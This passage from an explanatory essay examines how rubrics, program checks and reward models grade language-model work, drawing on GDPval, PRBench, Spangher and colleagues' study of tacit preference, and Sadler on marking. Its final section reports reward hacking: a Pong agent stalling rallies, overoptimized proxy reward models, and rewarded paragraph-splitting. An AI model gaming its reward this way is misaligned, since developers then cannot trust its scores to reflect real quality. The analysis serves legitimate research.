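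Tasks also stop being useful once the model nearly always passes them, so a developer has to keep buying harder ones as the model improves. PUFF's rules needed revision when they were wrong or medicine changed, but they stayed useful however well the program applied them.

### Tasks specified until they can be graded

Pareto complains in an article that the need to grade tasks automatically is spoiling them. To get a task approved, its writer adds strict formatting and instructions until a rigid rubric can score it. This can remove decisions that would have needed an expert and rule out correct but unusual approaches. The article describes dozens of projects whose tasks were supposed to require expert reasoning but instead tested whether the model followed instructions.

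Pareto has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells data from experts and presents better verification as the future of its market. It gives no example of a task before and after such changes. It claims that about 90 percent of expert work depends on subjective judgement, and says this figure is an approximate average from its own projects. But the mechanism it describes is plausible, and other sources partly support it.

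One of PRBench's sample conversations begins with a question about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. The rubric gives 10 points for at least three numerical early-warning signs and another 10 for stating all four steps on a list. An answer with two well-chosen warning signs gets none of the first 10 points. A developer could make the criterion fair by asking for three signs in the prompt, but then the model would only have to follow an instruction, not decide how much warning the bank needs.

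Adding the missing function name to the pylint task made it fairer without giving away an important part of the repair. In professional work, though, the detail that would make a task fair may be the decision the task was supposed to teach. If the developer leaves that detail out of the prompt, the verifier may reject good answers that handle it differently.

Quality checks can add to the pressure to drop subjective criteria. *FinProBench* (2026), which has 38 to 49 criteria per task, describes an automated check that flags subjective criteria for revision unless they come with a fixed scoring standard. This is sensible if the aim is for graders to agree, but an expert may find it easier to delete a criterion such as "the recommendation is prudent" than to write a standard for prudence. The rubric then no longer covers prudence.

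GDPval provides the best evidence that detailed prompts account for some of models' performance. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, so its scores apply to work that an expert can explain in a prompt. Kourabi and Patel think GDPval is skewed towards unusually specific digital work.

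On the other hand, when experts compared GDPval's prompts with the instructions they would expect in real work, they rated only 2 to 3 percent as too detailed and about 8 percent as not detailed enough. This is a weak test of Pareto's complaint, because experts scored GDPval by comparing finished work, so there was less reason to add details to the prompts for a grader's benefit. A similar survey of training tasks scored by a program or a rubric would be more informative.

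A prompt can leave out details that its rubric checks. PaperBench's agents had to work out from the paper what to reproduce, without seeing the hundreds of criteria the judge would use to grade them. PRBench's criteria for handling uncertainty reward a model for stating its assumptions, asking a useful question or working through alternatives. These criteria are specific, but the model still has to notice that something is missing. Writing them takes an expert who can foresee where a good answer might go, and the effort PaperBench required suggests how much work this takes.

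The complaint is therefore probably right about some tasks, but nobody has measured how many. A direct test would train one model on fully specified tasks and another on the same tasks with shorter prompts, then give both the kind of vague request a client sends to a lawyer or analyst. GDPval's experiment changed only the prompts given to a finished model, so it shows that GPT-5 depended on the details, but not whether training on less detailed prompts would have taught it to work without them.

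## How much of a judgement of quality can be stated

Researchers can estimate what a rubric leaves out by collecting choices that people have already made and testing how accurately its written criteria predict them. If a model trained directly on the choices predicts them better, it has probably learned something the criteria omit.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this with 2.8 million texts from seven fields: code, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They used choices people had made for their own reasons, such as maintainers merging code, editors placing stories on a homepage and readers upvoting jokes, rather than asking anyone to rate the texts. The collection covers 317 million judgements, but only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes.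 The rest are totals of votes and engagement.

### Three ways to predict a choice

The simplest of the team's predictors uses only programs, which measure things such as a text's length or whether a patch passes its tests.

A second predictor adds written criteria. For fiction, these include a rhythm that works when read aloud and enough small tensions to keep people reading. A model judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scores the text on one criterion at a time as 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable". Another model learns from past choices how much weight to give each score. Some of the criteria came from a collection of 53,413 that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Language models proposed others after comparing texts that people had chosen with texts they hadn't.

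The third predictor, the full model, is a small language model (Llama-3.1-8B) trained on the texts and the choices. It can also use the criterion scores if they help, but its training includes no explicit description of what makes a text good.

Spangher and colleagues compare the predictors by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen story that readers favoured than to a randomly chosen story that they did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

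For stories on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt, the programs reached 0.609, the programs and criteria together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. The verifiability gap is what the written criteria add to the programs, here 0.056. The articulability gap is what the full model adds to programs and criteria together, here 0.127. Some choices are harder to predict than others, so the team also divides what the stated model achieves above chance by what the full model achieves above chance:

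articulated share = (AUC of the stated model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 0.57.

Programs and criteria together therefore account for about 57 percent of what the full model can predict about readers' upvotes, and programs alone for about 37 percent. These are shares of predictive accuracy, so they don't measure what fraction of readers' reasons can be stated.

### Results by field

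| Judgement | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors put a news story in a prominent place on the homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Voters favour an answer on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| A US agency responds to a public comment on a proposed rule | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Readers upvote a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
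| Voters favour an answer on a mathematics site | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Researchers cite a paper often | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Readers upvote a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The articulated share for each field was at least 85 percent in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. It was lower for some individual tasks, as low as 74 percent in mathematics and 72 percent in code.

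The share also depended on who was choosing. For machine learning papers, it was 64 percent for selection for special presentation at a conference, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. Across 28 tasks, the unstated share tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues see this as a sign of collective tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins's term for norms that a group holds jointly and changes too often to write down. A simpler explanation is that editors and juries must defend their choices, so they rely more on reasons they can give, while anonymous voters don't have to justify theirs. On either account, it is easier for a developer to match the judgement of a few accountable experts than that of a crowd.

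### Jokes and the judge's own sense of humour

Written criteria brought the typical articulated share for humour to 85 percent, although the team had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs alone captured only about 30 percent. In a separate test on upvoted jokes, eight criteria that a language model wrote did almost as well as a bank of 74, with an AUC of 0.678 compared with 0.689.

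The best joke criteria make this less surprising. One is whether the joke sets up an expectation and then overturns it, which is a real comic technique. Another is whether people are likely to share the joke, which is close to asking whether they will upvote it. A comedian who told a novice to write jokes that people will share would have explained almost nothing. The criterion works because the judge has learned something about what people find funny from an enormous number of jokes and people's reactions to them.

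The articulated share therefore measures how much judgement a few words can elicit from a capable model. This is the right measure for a developer, whose verifier will include such a model, as HealthBench's did. But it is weak evidence against Polanyi, because much of the judgement remains unstated in the model.

### What the programs checked

Programs meant to check correctness were bad at predicting which answer the asker of a mathematics question would accept. Their AUC was at most 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for written criteria such as a clear argument with no jumps. If most answers on the site are roughly correct, the asker may choose the one easiest to follow.

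The programs were also poor checks of correctness. Spangher and colleagues audited the 940 program features behind their main results and found that only 17 established a fact about the text by running or looking something up, all by running software tests on code. Another 918 were statistics of the text, such as its length or structure.

One of the fiction programs, meant to measure whether a story has a classical plot, shows how little such statistics can capture. The number of words makes up 40 percent of the score, the number of paragraphs 30 percent, and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" stay about as frequent after the first third the other 30 percent. A text in which nothing happens scores 0.77 if it has 500 words in eight paragraphs and passes the last test.

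In most fields, then, the verifiability gap is between text statistics and written criteria, as the authors accept. It is weak evidence of what a purpose-built verifier could check. On one set of competition problems, the team could compare the final answer with a key for 46 percent of the solutions. This check alone had an AUC of 0.649, but it added nothing to the text statistics, apparently because the text of correct solutions already differed from that of incorrect ones.

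### Which model picks what people chose

In RL, a verifier has to rank attempts at the same task, so a more relevant test is whether it can pick the best of several answers to one question. The team used the stated model and the full model to each pick the best from groups such as the stories written for one prompt, then checked which picks people had preferred.

The full model did better than the stated model in 13 of 16 tasks. For stories, the full model chose one that readers had favoured about 6 more times per 100 prompts than the stated model did. For citations, the difference was 17 per 100, and when the two models disagreed and one of them was right, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the stated model.

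A small gap in AUC did not guarantee a small loss in correct picks. On the mathematics site, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but relying on the stated model led to about 7 fewer correct picks per 100 for accepted answers and only about 1 fewer for votes. When the candidates are close in quality, a slight scoring error is enough to change which one is picked. A rubric that separates good work from bad across thousands of tasks could therefore still be poor at choosing among candidates for the same task.

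For each prompt, the team also collected 18 stories from three language models, added human ones, and ranked them all with both predictors. The full model's top-ranked story was at about the 70th percentile on the stated model's list, while the stated model's top-ranked story was only at about the 60th on the full model's list. For a prompt about a necromancer, the stated model gave a higher rank to a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, which earned full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model gave a higher rank to a first-person account with no dialogue, which earned full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff.

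Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by stated criteria loses unstated quality, as Goodhart's law would predict (a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it). The evidence for this is thin. Nobody asked readers which of the AI-written stories they preferred, so both predictors could be wrong. The full model can also learn from the criterion scores, which could make it agree with the stated model more than the stated model agrees with it. The team only ranked finished stories and left an RL run to future work, so the drop in quality that Mahmoud and colleagues observed during rubric training remains more direct evidence.

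### Looking for missing criteria

Finding more criteria would probably do little to narrow the articulability gap for stories. The stated model's AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the curve was flattening towards 0.668.

To estimate what a longer search would find, the team borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In the last round for stories, about 37 percent of the criteria that the language models proposed were new. The whole search had raised the AUC by 0.015. If the most valuable criteria tend to turn up first, the undiscovered 37 percent should be worth no more, in proportion, than the discovered 63 percent:

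0.015 × 0.367 / (1 − 0.367) = 0.009.

That would put the ceiling for stated criteria at 0.674, far below the full model's 0.792.

The estimate of 57 percent was too low. When the team added criteria from three other published search methods, the AUC for stories rose to 0.703. With the 0.009 allowance, the ceiling is 0.712, which raises the articulated share to 73 percent. Across the 13 tasks where the team could make this comparison, the average unstated share fell from 38 to 21 percent. The full model still beat the revised ceiling on 12 of these tasks, though on one of them by only 0.001.

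The team also tested the estimate by stopping each search early and comparing the prediction with what later rounds found. According to an appendix, the estimate held in 18 of 30 trials, and in 13 of 16 from the third round onwards, although a footnote in the main text says it held in all 30. The gap is therefore probably real in most of these tasks, but its size depends heavily on how hard somebody looks for criteria.

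No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert in the field might have named something the automated searches missed. Gunjal and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that an expert's rubric would have made a large difference, since physicians' rubrics there did no better than rubrics that a model derived from good answers.

### Weak judges and misleading cues

A judge that misreads the criteria would make them look less useful than they are. The team repeated some tasks with other judges. For stories, the stated model's AUC ranged from 0.619 with the weakest judge to 0.660 with Gemma. Combining seven judges' scores added only about 0.005 on the two tasks where the team tried it. Rewriting the criteria to suit each judge added at most 0.05.

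Given these results, a slightly better judge is unlikely to close the gap for stories. But all the judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and they had to give their verdicts immediately. The team excluded models that reason before answering because they did not fit the format. More capable judges generally did better, so a leading reasoning model might raise the stated share further.

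The full model could look better than it is if it had learned cues unrelated to quality. On question-and-answer sites, early answers have longer to collect votes. Company press releases in standard newswire format may get more coverage because of who sent them. For stories, the team listed 70 possible cues, including the density of short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. They then removed everything a linear formula could predict from those cues from the full model's score. The full model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the stated model's 0.665.

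The full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks with this test: stories, citations and whether an agency agreed with a public comment. According to the paper, the other ten results are uninformative, because the procedure also removes real quality that accompanies a cue. For instance, a longer story may have more votes because it is better, and removing the effect of length removes that too. This is a fair point, but it leaves good evidence for stories and citations that the model's lead isn't just due to misleading cues, and little such evidence for most other tasks.

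Applying both corrections to stories gives 0.212/0.237, an articulated share of 89 percent. That figure is too high, because the calculation removes the cues from the full model but not from the stated one. When the team added the full model to the criteria and cues combined, the AUC rose by 0.099, which suggests that plenty was still missing. A reasonable reading is that written criteria capture more than half of the full model's information about popular stories, but probably well under nine-tenths.

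### Popularity, quality and tacit knowledge

These figures measure what people chose, which may differ from what was good. Citations reflect attention as well as merit, and a maintainer may reject a sound patch because the project has other priorities. The criteria that predict citations also agree only moderately with those that predict prizes (rank correlation 0.47). A verifier that matched Reddit's votes perfectly would help to train a model to write popular stories, which may not be good ones.

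Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap, such as too few criteria or poor judges. What remained is consistent with tacit knowledge but does not prove it, and they do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. To find out what the criteria lacked, two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the stated model did not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist near the end, or a fresh idea, qualities they could name but found hard to describe further.

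Novelty may be a different kind of problem from the other two. The criterion "the idea is original" is easy to write down, but a judge that is given one story at a time can't compare it with what else people posted that month, whereas the full model has processed thousands of stories from the same forum. In such cases the judge may need more context rather than a better-worded criterion.

### Marking essays by preset criteria

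University teachers met the same difficulty long before anyone used a rubric to train a model. Many universities now expect markers to publish their criteria in advance and mark against them. Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that such schemes do not represent the full complexity of judging many qualities at once and can distort grades. He identified six anomalies in how markers approach the task and concluded that explicit grading models have a weaker theoretical basis than people commonly suppose.

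Suppose a marker gives an essay 7 out of 10 for each of argument, evidence, structure and style. She still thinks it is the best in the class, because it presents the evidence exactly where the argument requires it. Another essay is dull but gets four 8s, so it ranks higher. The marker can accept a result she believes is wrong, or she can adjust the marks until the total matches the grade she had in mind. If she adjusts them, she is using the criteria to justify a decision she made without them.

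One possible remedy is to let the marks interact, for example by giving credit when argument and evidence are both strong. Spangher and colleagues tried several methods that do this, and none predicted people's choices better. Their texts were not student essays, but the result suggests that the problem is often a quality missing from the list rather than the way the marks are combined.

Sadler thought that holistic appraisal, in which the marker judges the work as a whole, deserved more investigation. Defenders of rubrics reply that published criteria tell students what a task requires and let a student who gets a low mark see why. Criteria also let a teacher mark each piece of work against a standard instead of against the rest of the class. And an overall impression can be wrong. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared clinicians' diagnoses with simple formulas fitted to those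 clinicians' past decisions. The formulas were often more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same weights every time. A marker's overall grade may therefore depart from her criteria because she is tired, and not only because she has seen something they omit.

Written rules do not guarantee consistency, however. Spangher and colleagues cite a study of food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

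The replies about fairness to students matter less for training a model, but the reply about noise matters a lot. Without a rubric, the model judge in FrontierFinance matched experts' grades poorly. Sadler's objection still applies to the strongest work, where several attempts meet every criterion and the best one differs in a way that nobody listed.

### Learning from choices without stating criteria

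A reward model is the equivalent of holistic appraisal in AI training. It learns from people's choices and supplies the score in RL. The full model in Spangher and colleagues' study is this kind of predictor, although they did not use it to train another model.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the approach well known in 2017 with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody had to state what a good backflip looks like or write a program to score one, which would have been difficult.

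The reward model gives each clip, or each answer from a language model, a number. The difference between two numbers determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.9, the model predicts that people will choose A about 75 percent of the time. If a person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After many comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has judged. In 2022 OpenAI used this method to train language models to follow instructions, shortly before it released ChatGPT.

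Reward models trained on such choices used to be the dominant approach, according to Spangher and colleagues. Developers now also rely heavily on programmatic checks and on model judges with written criteria, partly because people's choices become more expensive to collect as tasks get longer and more varied. Comparing two short clips takes seconds, while GDPval's experts needed almost two hours for a first comparison of professional work.

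The number of choices required can also be large. The team trained the full model for stories on up to 76,867 texts, and its AUC was still rising at the end by roughly 0.03 with each doubling of the data. At GDPval's rate of about $86 per comparison, the same number of comparisons would cost a developer $6.6 million for one kind of work. Reddit's readers voted for free, but no public site has tens of thousands of votes on confidential legal memos or audit reports.

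Written criteria compare better with the full model when there is less data. On two question-and-answer sites, the team trained the full model to predict which answer would win a reward that a user had offered. With an eighth of the data, the model had no measurable advantage over the criteria and known cues combined. With all the data, its advantage was 0.013 on the mathematics site and 0.006 on Stack Overflow. A developer who has only a few thousand judgements may therefore lose little by writing criteria, at least for work like this.

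Reward models are also open to reward hacking. In the 2017 experiments, when the team collected all the comparisons in advance rather than throughout training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in language models. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate its choices. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

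The story predictor would probably have the same weakness. Some of its accuracy came from cues such as the density of short paragraphs. These cues do little harm when the predictor ranks stories by people who don't know about it, but a model trained on its scores would be rewarded for breaking up paragraphs whether or not the story improved. If the stories were scored with a rubric, a developer who noticed this could add a criterion the same day. With a reward model, the developer would first have to work out which habit was being rewarded, then collect new choices between stories with and without it, and retrain the reward model.
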